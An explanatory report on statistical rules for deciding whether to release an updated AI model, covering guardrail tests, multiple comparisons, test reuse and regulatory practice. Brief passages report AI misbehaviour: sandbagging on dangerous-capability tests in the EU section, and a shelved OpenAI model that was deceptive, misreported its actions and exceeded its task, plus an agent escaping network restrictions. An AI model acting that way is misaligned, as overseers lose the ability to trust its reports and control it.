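Developers who require every guardrail to pass can define passing differently. Some block a candidate only if it is significantly worse, meaning that the whole 95% interval for the change lies below zero. Others use a non-inferiority test, which a candidate passes only if the whole interval lies above −ε, where the margin ε is the largest acceptable drop. With too little data, a candidate passes the first test but fails the second.

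Suppose the furniture shop tests over-refusal on 200 harmless requests. The candidate declines 5 that the incumbent answered and answers 2 that the incumbent declined. With the paired formula:

- Change: (2 − 5) / 200 = −1.5 points
- Standard error: √[(0.010 + 0.025 − 0.015²) / 200] ≈ 1.3 points
- 95% interval: about −4.1 to 1.1 points

The interval includes zero, so there is no significant drop and the candidate passes the weak rule. It also includes losses of 3 and 4 points, so the candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points.

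The weak rule becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller, so a developer who wants a candidate to pass could test less. If the shop had tried only 20 requests and the candidate had lost 3 of them, the observed loss would be 15 points, but the interval would run from about −31 to just above zero, so the candidate would pass. With 100,000 requests, a loss of 0.2 points could be statistically significant and block a candidate over a difference that hardly matters.

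A non-significant difference can easily be mistaken for proof of equality, as in the live results for CARE. The share of customer ratings that were four or five stars out of five was 1.7 percentage points higher for the fifth version of the company's model than for GPT‑5.4. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.47), and Jiang and colleagues describe the result as parity. But that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +6 points. The company's model could be 3 points worse, so the result would not pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

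Even if the shop's two versions are equally good overall but get different results on 3.5% of requests, a test with 200 requests and a 2-point margin passes the candidate only about a third of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 690 requests.

The margin should be based on how much harm is acceptable, not on what the test can detect. If the shop receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, a margin of 2 points accepts up to 200 more wrongful refusals a day, and someone should be willing to defend that number. The shop also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since after an interval of −4.1 to 1.1 it would be tempting to decide that 5 points had been acceptable all along. A margin of zero doesn't work because an equally good candidate would pass only 2.5% of the time, however large the test.

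A candidate can be significantly worse and still within the margin. With a margin of 1 point, an interval from −0.9 to −0.1 shows a real but tolerable loss. Spotify's rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, blocks such a change anyway. It has four conditions:

1. At least one goal metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric is significantly worse, including metrics without a margin, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
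4. No check on the experiment itself fails. One such check is whether the two groups have the planned sizes.

The third condition alone would be the weak rule, but here it only adds to the second. It makes the rule stricter than the margin alone would, so a company willing to accept small losses might have the third condition trigger a review instead. The fourth condition is just as useful offline, where a script that crashed on some of the candidate's longest answers could leave the two versions with different sets of cases.

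### What many gates cost

Every added gate is another chance to block a good candidate. Suppose ten independent tests each look for a significant drop and each has a 5% false-alarm rate. A harmless change passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the rule blocks it 40% of the time. Non-inferiority tests can be harsher. The power of such a test is the chance that it clears a candidate that really is good enough:

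| Power of each test | Chance that ten independent tests all clear a good candidate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

If a candidate must pass ten independent guardrail tests, each with the customary 80% power, a good candidate will fail at least one of them about nine times in ten. Real metrics are usually correlated, which makes the problem smaller. If all ten tests always gave the same result, a good candidate's chance of passing would be 80%, the same as for one test. But developers rarely know the correlations well enough to rely on them.

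The usual remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. Schultzberg and colleagues show that this is right for tests that give the candidate another chance to pass, but wrong for tests that give it another chance to fail.

**Goal metrics.** If an improvement on any one of several goal metrics is enough, each added metric raises the chance that a useless candidate will appear to improve at least one by luck. With five independent goal metrics, each tested at a 5% false-positive rate, that chance is 23%. Dividing the rate by the number of goal metrics, here to 1% each, brings the chance back below 5%.

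**Guardrail metrics.** All guardrails have to pass, so a harmful candidate must get past the test for the very metric it harms. Adding other guardrails can't make that easier, and the false-positive rate needs no correction. Correcting it anyway would make every guardrail harder to pass and block more good candidates. What needs correcting is the power. If the company will tolerate a probability β of blocking a good candidate, and there are G guardrails plus the goal, each test may miss with a probability of at most

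β / (G + 1)

With nine guardrails and an overall β of 20%, each test can have a β of 2%, so it needs 98% power. That takes about twice as many cases as 80% power.

Each test for a significant drop can raise a false alarm, so the company should divide a total false-alarm rate among these tests. That total has to be smaller than β, the permitted risk of blocking a good candidate. Otherwise, false alarms alone could use up that risk, however much data the company collected.

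The simplest correction is to have fewer gates. A metric should be a gate only if the developer would give up a good change because of it. The other metrics can still appear in the report as clues. Schultzberg and colleagues considered merging everything into one overall criterion, which would avoid the problem of many tests. They found that designing such a criterion takes long research and broad agreement, that a single criterion may not suit a company with diverse products, and that its results can be hard to understand.

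### A complete decision

The furniture shop's assistant now runs on models from two families, A and B. Customers still complain about unnecessary questions, so the shop tries a more careful line in the prompt: "Ask a follow-up question only if the answer would change what you do." Before testing, it writes down its rule:

1. The goal metric is the share of return requests solved within four messages. The whole interval for the gain has to lie above zero.
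2. Three guardrails have margins: 1 point for cancelling the right order, 1.5 points for promising only refunds that the shop owes, and 2 points for answering harmless requests.
3. Testers search both versions for failures with equal effort, then write fresh cases of the kind they find. The margin on these is 5 points, because such customers are rare.
4. An experienced employee can delay the release by describing a specific worry, which the shop then has to test.
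5. The shop decides separately for each family.

The first three points create five gates per family. To give a good candidate an 80% chance of passing all of them, each gate may miss with a probability of 4%, so each needs 96% power. For cancellations, the shop expects the two versions to differ on about 2% of cases. It therefore needs (1.96 + 1.75)² × 0.02 / 0.01², or about 2,750 cases, and rounds up to 2,800. The same calculation gives the other test sizes. The results are changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

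| Measure | Cases | Interval must lie above | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns solved in four messages | 1,400 | 0 | +8.0 (5.6 to 10.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Right order cancelled | 2,800 | −1 | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | −0.5 (−1.1 to 0.1) |
| Refund promises valid | 1,900 | −1.5 | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.4) | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.6) |
| Harmless requests answered | 1,250 | −2 | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.5) | +0.1 (−0.9 to 1.1) |
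| Adversarial cases handled correctly | 200 | −5 | −0.5 (−3.1 to 2.1) | −13.5 (−18.6 to −8.4) |

Family A passes every gate. Family B fails two, but a team that skipped the adversarial search could easily have promoted it. Its other four changes average +1.1 points, so it would pass a rule like CARE's, and none of its three guardrails shows a significant drop. Without the adversarial search, it would have failed only the non-inferiority test on cancellations, and by a small margin.

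The shop then reads the 43 cancellations that family B lost. In 30 of them, the customer had two open orders. The adversarial search had separately found the same problem, with hurried customers who have two open orders and name neither. In such cases, the candidate on family B cancels the newer order without asking which one the customer means, apparently because it could cancel either. The shop now understands the specific fault behind the borderline statistical result.

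A longtime customer-service employee is also worried about family A. After reading 30 transcripts, the employee feels that the assistant now states delivery dates too confidently, which no metric covers. OpenAI overruled its testers in a similar situation, but the shop's rule requires a test. The shop and the employee define the failure as stating a delivery date that the assistant hasn't looked up, and set a margin of 2 points. In 600 new conversations about deliveries, the incumbent does this 12 times and the candidate 15 times. The candidate avoids 8 of the incumbent's failures and adds 11 of its own, a change of −0.5 points. The interval of −1.9 to 0.9 is just within the margin, so the candidate passes. The employee may have noticed a change in tone that does little harm, or a small real effect, so the shop decides to keep counting such statements after the release.

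The shop decides to release the new line gradually on family A and keep the old prompt on family B. Customers served by family B will still have to answer unnecessary questions, and the shop gives up a likely gain of 5 points there. For its next attempt, the shop adds a sentence telling the assistant always to ask when a customer has more than one open order. This new candidate has to pass the gates on new cases.

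### When the evidence conflicts

A developer doesn't always need to discard a candidate that fails a gate. Holding the release is sensible if the possible harm would be hard to undo, or if a short test could settle the question, as with the delivery dates. The hold should have an end date and a named test so that it doesn't become a rejection by default.

Limiting where a change applies works when the harm is confined to a clearly defined set of cases. The shop did not use the new line with one model family. It could also have used the line only in conversations about returns, which would have prevented the original wrong cancellations too. Because the shop chose its restriction after seeing the results, it has to confirm the narrower version on new cases.

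Collecting more cases helps when an interval is too wide to support a decision and nobody knows of a specific fault. If family B's true loss on cancellations is 0.5 points, the shop needs about 7,900 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 1 point. Here the money is better spent on fixing the known fault with two open orders.

The developer should fix the number of extra cases before collecting them. If the shop adds 500 at a time and stops as soon as the candidate passes, a bad candidate gets another chance to pass at each check. Group sequential tests allow several checks by setting stricter limits at each one, which keeps the overall error rate at the planned level. Schultzberg and colleagues use these tests in their simulations to check for deterioration at ten points during an experiment.

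A gradual release can show what offline tests can't. Between the first two versions of CARE's model, the combined offline score rose from 93.29 to 94.39, but in live use the model's customer satisfaction gap behind GPT‑5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Early ratings were few, so part of that change may be due to chance. During the live comparison, Meituan also tracked how often the assistant passed customers to staff, but only as a secondary signal, since doing so can be the right choice.

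The developer should set the conditions for a rollback before the first user sees the candidate. Suppose the shop uses the new prompt for 5% of customers until the assistant has handled 1,000 cancellations. With the old prompt, about 1% of cancellations led to a complaint that the assistant had cancelled the wrong order, so the shop expects about 10 complaints and decides to roll back if it gets 20. If the complaint rate hasn't changed, the chance of getting that many is about 0.3%. If the rate has tripled, the chance is about 98%.

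But if the rate has only doubled, the trigger is reached about half the time. A rollback trigger is a test for a significant drop and has the same weakness, so a first week without reaching it doesn't make up for a guardrail that the candidate failed. The shop therefore keeps a comparison group on the old prompt at each later stage and recalculates the trigger as the number of cancellations grows, so that it can detect smaller increases before everyone has the new version.

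## When many candidates are judged on the same tests

A decision rule that is reliable for one candidate becomes less reliable when a developer applies it to many. The furniture shop might try ten wordings of a new line and keep the best, revise its prompt every week, or let a program write hundreds of versions. Each attempt needs test cases, and the shop will probably reuse the ones it has. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three causes of false promotions in such a search:

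- Choosing the best of several candidates favours those with lucky scores.
- Testing again and again gives useless candidates more chances to pass.
- Designing later candidates from earlier results fits them to the particular cases in the test.

Using new test cases in every round would remove only the last problem. The other two occur even if the developer never reuses a case.

### The best of ten equal candidates

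Suppose the shop writes ten new prompts, all exactly as good as the current one. Each prompt's measured gain has a standard error of 1.1 points, as in the earlier comparison on 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten measured gains is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner will appear to gain about 1.7 points on average.

| Equal candidates | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | Apparent gain |
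|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8 points |

In practice the errors are partly correlated, because the shop subtracts the same incumbent's score from all ten candidates' scores. A correlation of *r* multiplies the apparent gain of the best candidate by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that gain to about 1.2 points.

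*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect, also known as the winner's curse, for business decisions. The highest scorer is still the best bet among the ten, but the estimate of its value is too optimistic, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, so its score is poor evidence that it beats the incumbent. The overestimate is smaller when the candidates really differ, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulations, because a clearly better candidate doesn't need luck to win.

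Running the winner and the incumbent again on new cases corrects this. The apparent gain of a winner that is no better than the incumbent then averages zero. If the shop skips this step, the lucky score can also lead it to reject better prompts later. A new prompt that is truly 1 point better than the winner would look 0.7 points worse than the winner's stored score.

Testing one candidate a week causes the same problem, only more slowly. If a useless candidate has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is about 72%, assuming the tests are independent. Many automated searches use a much weaker rule: they keep any version whose score goes up, which lets through about half of the candidates that are only as good as the current version. An agent can also get a second chance by resubmitting the same method, as some of the automated researchers in Anthropic's study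 did.

### Fitting candidates to the test

Later candidates can fit the test cases even if nobody has seen the right answers. Suppose the shop tests filters for detecting fraudulent refund claims on 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. A program creates 100 filters that label every claim by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 54% by luck.

The program then keeps the filters that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, and takes their majority vote. This vote is right about 57% of the time on the 1,000 test claims, but 50% of the time on new claims. The program had access only to the scores, but each score contained a little information about the right answers, and the vote combined it.

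A correction for the number of tests doesn't solve this. With the Bonferroni correction for 101 filters, a score would have to exceed about 55.5%, and the combined filter's score usually will. The correction assumes that the developer chose each candidate without using the test's results, but the program built the combined filter from those results.

### Twenty-seven private versions on Chatbot Arena

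The best-known public dispute about choosing the best of many candidates concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and models are ranked by a score based on these votes. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model there without publishing every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited data from 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's NeurIPS abstract adds that the one model made public after these tests took second place.

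The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper's simulations give inconsistent figures, about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions and so had nothing to do with real scores. They put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in.

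Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap.

That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the advantage comes from choosing among noisy scores. If the intervals of about 21 points either way are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then raise the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22. More votes would reduce both figures, which makes Arena's lower estimate plausible for models with many votes.

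The advantage is only partly luck, because a company's versions usually differ. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. According to The Decoder, the operators consider private testing a legitimate way to find the version that users prefer. New votes would confirm a real preference, but that preference may not reflect general quality. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the site was customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

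The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, concluded that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows companies to test several private versions, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. This removes the part of the score that came from luck if the final ranking uses only the new votes. Averaging old and new votes would reduce that part but not remove it.

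### Stopping a test when the evidence is strong enough

Automated searches need a rule that works without a person watching. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes one for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts. The test works like a series of bets:

1. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Both versions answer the same case. If both are right or both are wrong, the test moves on to the next case.
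3. If only the candidate is right, the wealth grows by half. If only the incumbent is right, it halves.
4. The agent adopts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

When the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely. The factors 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check after every case without raising the risk of a false promotion above 5%. An ordinary test doesn't allow this repeated checking. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, because 1.5⁸ is about 26.

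This limit does not show how often a better candidate would pass the test. With these bets, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the cases where the versions differ. The candidate with 80 wins and 50 losses won 62%, so it would end with a wealth of about 0.1 and would pass only if an early run of wins had raised the wealth to 20. Smaller bets are better for detecting small improvements. If each win or loss changed the wealth by 23%, the same record would produce a final wealth of about 33.

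ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with only 40 reused test problems, and checked each accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment, the search could find one large real improvement among useless edits. The usual rule of keeping any change that scored higher accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer test answers. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did equally well, so the experiment supports careful testing more than it supports PACE itself.

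When no large improvement was available, the usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. When a smaller real gain of about 18 points was available, however, PACE achieved 14 points, while the usual rule achieved all 18 but also accepted harmful changes. These results come from five runs per setting.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate, so a run with 200 useless candidates could produce ten false promotions on average. The limit is also guaranteed only if the candidate was not designed using results from the same cases. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover reusing cases this way.

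### One error budget for the whole search

Sun and colleagues developed REUSE to limit the chance of even one false promotion in an entire search. The program that writes candidates can use a separate set of development data without limit. REUSE tests the candidates on a fixed set that the program cannot access, and returns only which candidate was promoted, or that all were rejected.

REUSE compares each candidate with the current version using a sign test, which calculates the probability that the candidate would win at least as often if the two were equally good. For the earlier example with 80 wins and 50 losses, that probability is about 0.5%. A candidate passes if the probability is below a threshold. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

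When the scores are hidden, the program learns only a yes-or-no decision about each candidate. With one candidate per round, ten rounds can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of decisions, compared with about 10³⁰ sequences of scores if the program saw a score out of 1,000 each time. The program's next candidates depend on the test set only through these decisions, so REUSE can treat the search as a long but finite list of ordinary comparisons and divide the permitted error among them.

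Let α be the permitted chance of any false promotion, *t* the round, *p* the number of earlier promotions and *K* the number of candidates per round. The earlier promotions can fall in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. Each comparison receives an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The factors cover all three causes of false promotion: t(t + 1) accounts for repeated testing, one factor of *K* for choosing among the current candidates, and C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ for the possible histories. The budgets of all comparisons that could ever occur add up to at most α.

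REUSE splits each budget between the sign test and calculating a lower bound on the total improvement so far. The table shows how the requirement grows if α is 5%, *K* is 8 and the sign test gets half the budget. The two versions answer 1,000 cases and differ on 130.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Sign-test threshold | Wins needed out of 130 | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 84 | 3.8 points |
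| 10 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 99 | 6.8 points |
| 200 | 3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 112 | 9.4 points |

A single one-sided test at the 5% level would need 75 wins, or a gain of 2 points. The thresholds become extremely small, but the required gain grows much more slowly than they shrink. A small team with 1,000 cases would still have to reject most real improvements. With the same share of differing cases, 100 times as many cases would reduce the required gain to about a tenth of its size.

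### What REUSE achieved

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, repeatedly changed a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches for each combination of method and test size, and each search lasted 200 rounds with up to 8 candidates per round. They counted a promotion as false if it did not improve performance on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives the results with 2,000 reused test cases. "Best-of-K" promotes the highest-scoring candidate in each round if it beats the current version.

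| Method | True gain | Promotions per search | False promotions in 30 searches | Gain overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 points |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 points |

About 19% of the promotions under best-of-K were false. More test cases helped little, and best-of-K still made 71 false promotions with 10,000 cases. REUSE again made none, and both methods gained 7.19 points. REUSE made only about 96 promotions in the smaller test, so its true false-promotion rate there could be as high as 3% even though none were observed to be false. The paired test stands in for PACE but uses a fixed number of cases, so its four errors don't show how PACE would have done.

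The false promotions hardly affected the final system. Best-of-K accepted many useless changes but ended up about as good as REUSE. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was that it needed only a quarter as many changes. That can matter in a real product, because every change might harm something the test doesn't measure.

REUSE's large advantage over the Bonferroni correction is harder to explain. REUSE promoted more than twice as many candidates, even though its thresholds would have been stricter after the first promotion if it tested all eight candidates in each round. The method also allows a developer to pick one candidate per round on development data, which would loosen its thresholds. Something other than how the error budget was divided may therefore account for much of the difference. With 10,000 cases, the gap in true gain shrank to 0.3 points.

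The experiment covers only one classification task on tabular data, and its proposer has only 7 billion parameters. A stronger proposer might exploit the test more effectively, or find larger gains that pass more easily. REUSE controls only one metric, so a candidate could pass while refusing more harmless requests or costing more to run. Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost to future work.

### Why reuse often does little harm

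Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years with less overfitting than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two famous image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where participants could follow a public ranking while they worked. They found little serious overfitting when they looked at the final rankings, which used separate data.

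Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful methods are usually simple to describe. They had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to those on hidden data. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the first agent's method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), but not the first agent's code. A description that short has little room for the peculiarities of individual test cases, yet the second agent roughly matched or beat the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases.

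The agents also did just as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best one so far. This suggests that methods like REUSE can hide the scores without slowing the search much.

The results changed when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the score. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. In all 38 of those cases, and in 6 of the other 64, a second agent working from a description of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the result. A developer can use the same check. If the shop's new prompt works because it tells the assistant to ask when an order is unclear, someone else should be able to write an equally good prompt from that description. If it works only with forty exact lines, each added after a particular test failure, the developer has probably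 fitted it to the test.

These findings are compatible with the 75 false promotions under best-of-K. There, too, the reused test overstated the total gain by less than half a point out of seven. Reuse seems to do little harm when tests are large and improvements are big, and more harm when a developer judges many small changes one at a time. The eight tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, except for the language-modelling task, which used a long text. The PACE experiments had only 40 test problems, and many product teams' tests are probably closer to that size.

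### Choosing a remedy

The remedies solve different problems, so a developer may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test, opened only for the chosen candidate | Lucky winners and fitting to the test | The seal is broken once the result guides later work |
| Fresh cases for every attempt | Fitting to old cases | Useless candidates still get repeated chances |
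| Accept-or-reject feedback | Limits fitting when cases are reused | Nobody learns why a candidate failed |
| Sequential test | Allows repeated checks during one comparison | Errors accumulate over many candidates |

Limited feedback conflicts with the advice to read the cases that a candidate lost. Reading them gives the developer far more information than an accept-or-reject decision. The shop can avoid the conflict because it receives new conversations every day:

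1. It tries as many wordings as it likes on development cases and reads all the answers.
2. It chooses one candidate and runs it and the incumbent on a sealed set of recent conversations, using its written release rule.
3. If the candidate fails, the shop can read the lost cases. It then moves the whole set to the development cases and seals a new one.

Replacing only the lost cases would make the test easier each time, because it would remove cases that at least one version gets wrong.

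If the shop uses a new sealed set for every attempt, the only remaining problem is that each attempt adds another chance of a false gain, and the shop can handle that with a much simpler budget than REUSE's. To keep the total chance of a false gain at α = 5%, it can allow a chance of α / [t(t + 1)] at attempt *t*, which gives 2.5%, 0.8% and 0.4% for the first three attempts. After a few years of weekly changes, hardly any candidate would pass, so the shop might start a new budget every year and accept up to a 5% chance of at least one false gain each year.

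## Release rules in medicine, driving and AI laboratories

The furniture shop can write its own release rule and change it whenever it likes. Makers of medical devices, driverless cars and the most capable AI models must also consider what regulators expect, although they still do much of the testing and often make the release decision themselves.

### Medical devices: reviewing the rule before the change

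In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI software several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews future changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again for each one.

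The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **The planned changes.** They should be specific enough to test and should keep the device within its intended use.
- **The method for making them.** This covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way the update reaches users.
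- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the changed device with the unmodified one, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers what all the changes do together.

The impact assessment therefore guards against both gradual drift and harmful interactions between changes.

Suppose a hospital uses software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient deteriorates, and nurses complain about false alarms. The plan allows the manufacturer to install a retrained version if false alarms fall and the share of real emergencies it catches drops by less than 1 percentage point. If false alarms fall and the 95% interval for the change in that share runs from −0.7 to +0.5 points, the manufacturer can install the new version. If the interval runs from −1.8 to +0.6, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version. Raising the 1-point limit afterwards, or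 extending the software to children, would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide whether a change to an AI medical device still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The main advantage of such a plan is that the FDA sees the acceptance criteria before anyone has a result to defend. But the manufacturer still runs the tests and applies the criteria, and the plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw. A plan for the next version of a general chatbot would be hard to write because the chatbot may change in thousands of ways at once.

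The FDA describes its guidance as nonbinding, so a manufacturer may propose a different approach. But the law requires the device to be authorised, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can no longer use that plan to avoid a new submission.

### Driving: better than people, or better than the last version?

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two baselines for driving software. Under a "positive risk balance", the software has to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. GAMAB, a French abbreviation meaning "globally at least as good", compares the software with existing or previous systems.

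The choice of baseline matters most for updates. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million kilometres on certain roads, the current driving software causes 1, and a candidate update causes 2. The candidate would cause half as many injuries as human drivers, but it would double the number of injuries on trips the software already drives.

Regulators have tended to use human driving performance as the baseline for automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines two such rules, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads or weather. Without that link, a developer could compare software that drives only on dry motorways with people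 who also drive on icy country lanes.

Either baseline can hide a local regression if the developer looks only at total risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* estimates total risk by taking each traffic scenario, multiplying how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, and adding up the results. In this invented example, the figures are expected injuries per million kilometres:

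| Scenario | Version in use | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A candidate driving system that is 10% safer overall but twice as dangerous to pedestrians would pass a limit on total harm, so the developer needs a separate limit for pedestrians. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* raises the related concern that, without a clearer definition of safety, the two regulations leave it uncertain how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

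Deaths are also too rare to count before each release. By the 3/n rule, a developer's cars would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death to rule out a rate above one death per 100 million kilometres. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on simulations and on staged scenarios likely to cause trouble, just as the shop wrote extra conversations about customers with two open orders.

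Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines evidence about the vehicle's hardware, the software's driving behaviour and the company's operations, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It deploys its system in a new environment, or under new operating conditions, when its methods together support the conclusion that the system is ready. It then monitors whether the vehicles meet the metrics it used to approve the deployment.

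Waymo's use of several kinds of evidence can catch problems that a single crash estimate would miss, such as unreliable brakes on a vehicle with a good driving program. But combining the evidence takes judgement, so an outsider with the same results might reach a different decision. Waymo also makes this judgement about its own product.

### The EU's reference models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect society on a large scale. The European Commission says these duties apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies can show that they comply by using a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary.

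The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a developer to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

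To use this route for a particular risk, the developer has to show that

- the reference model is acceptably safe under the Code, and the developer knows enough about it to make the comparison
- the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to occur
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- no known difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

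Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous, such as skill at cyberattacks. The allowance for negligible differences is necessary because, without it, a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher on every one of five independent benchmarks. But someone has to decide how large a difference can be and still count as negligible, and the developer has an interest in setting that limit high.

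The rule makes sense for small updates, since a full outside evaluation of every minor version would take up experts' time for little benefit. But the developer's own comparison can exempt a version from that evaluation, which leaves the comparison without an independent check. A model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities would also be more likely to qualify for the exemption, so the developer has to look for signs of this before trusting a low score.

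### OpenAI shelves one model and releases another

OpenAI planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT‑6 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan on 28 September after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

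Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. These gains may be connected to the losses, because a model that has learned to keep going past obstacles may also keep going past restrictions. An average of task success and obedience could have favoured the new model, but OpenAI decided against the launch because of the losses. This was in line with its promise after the GPT‑4o episode that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

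According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent escaped its network restrictions during training in September, but that incident involved a different model. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra because of the model's own test results. None of these three reports gives a failure rate or a threshold, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short.

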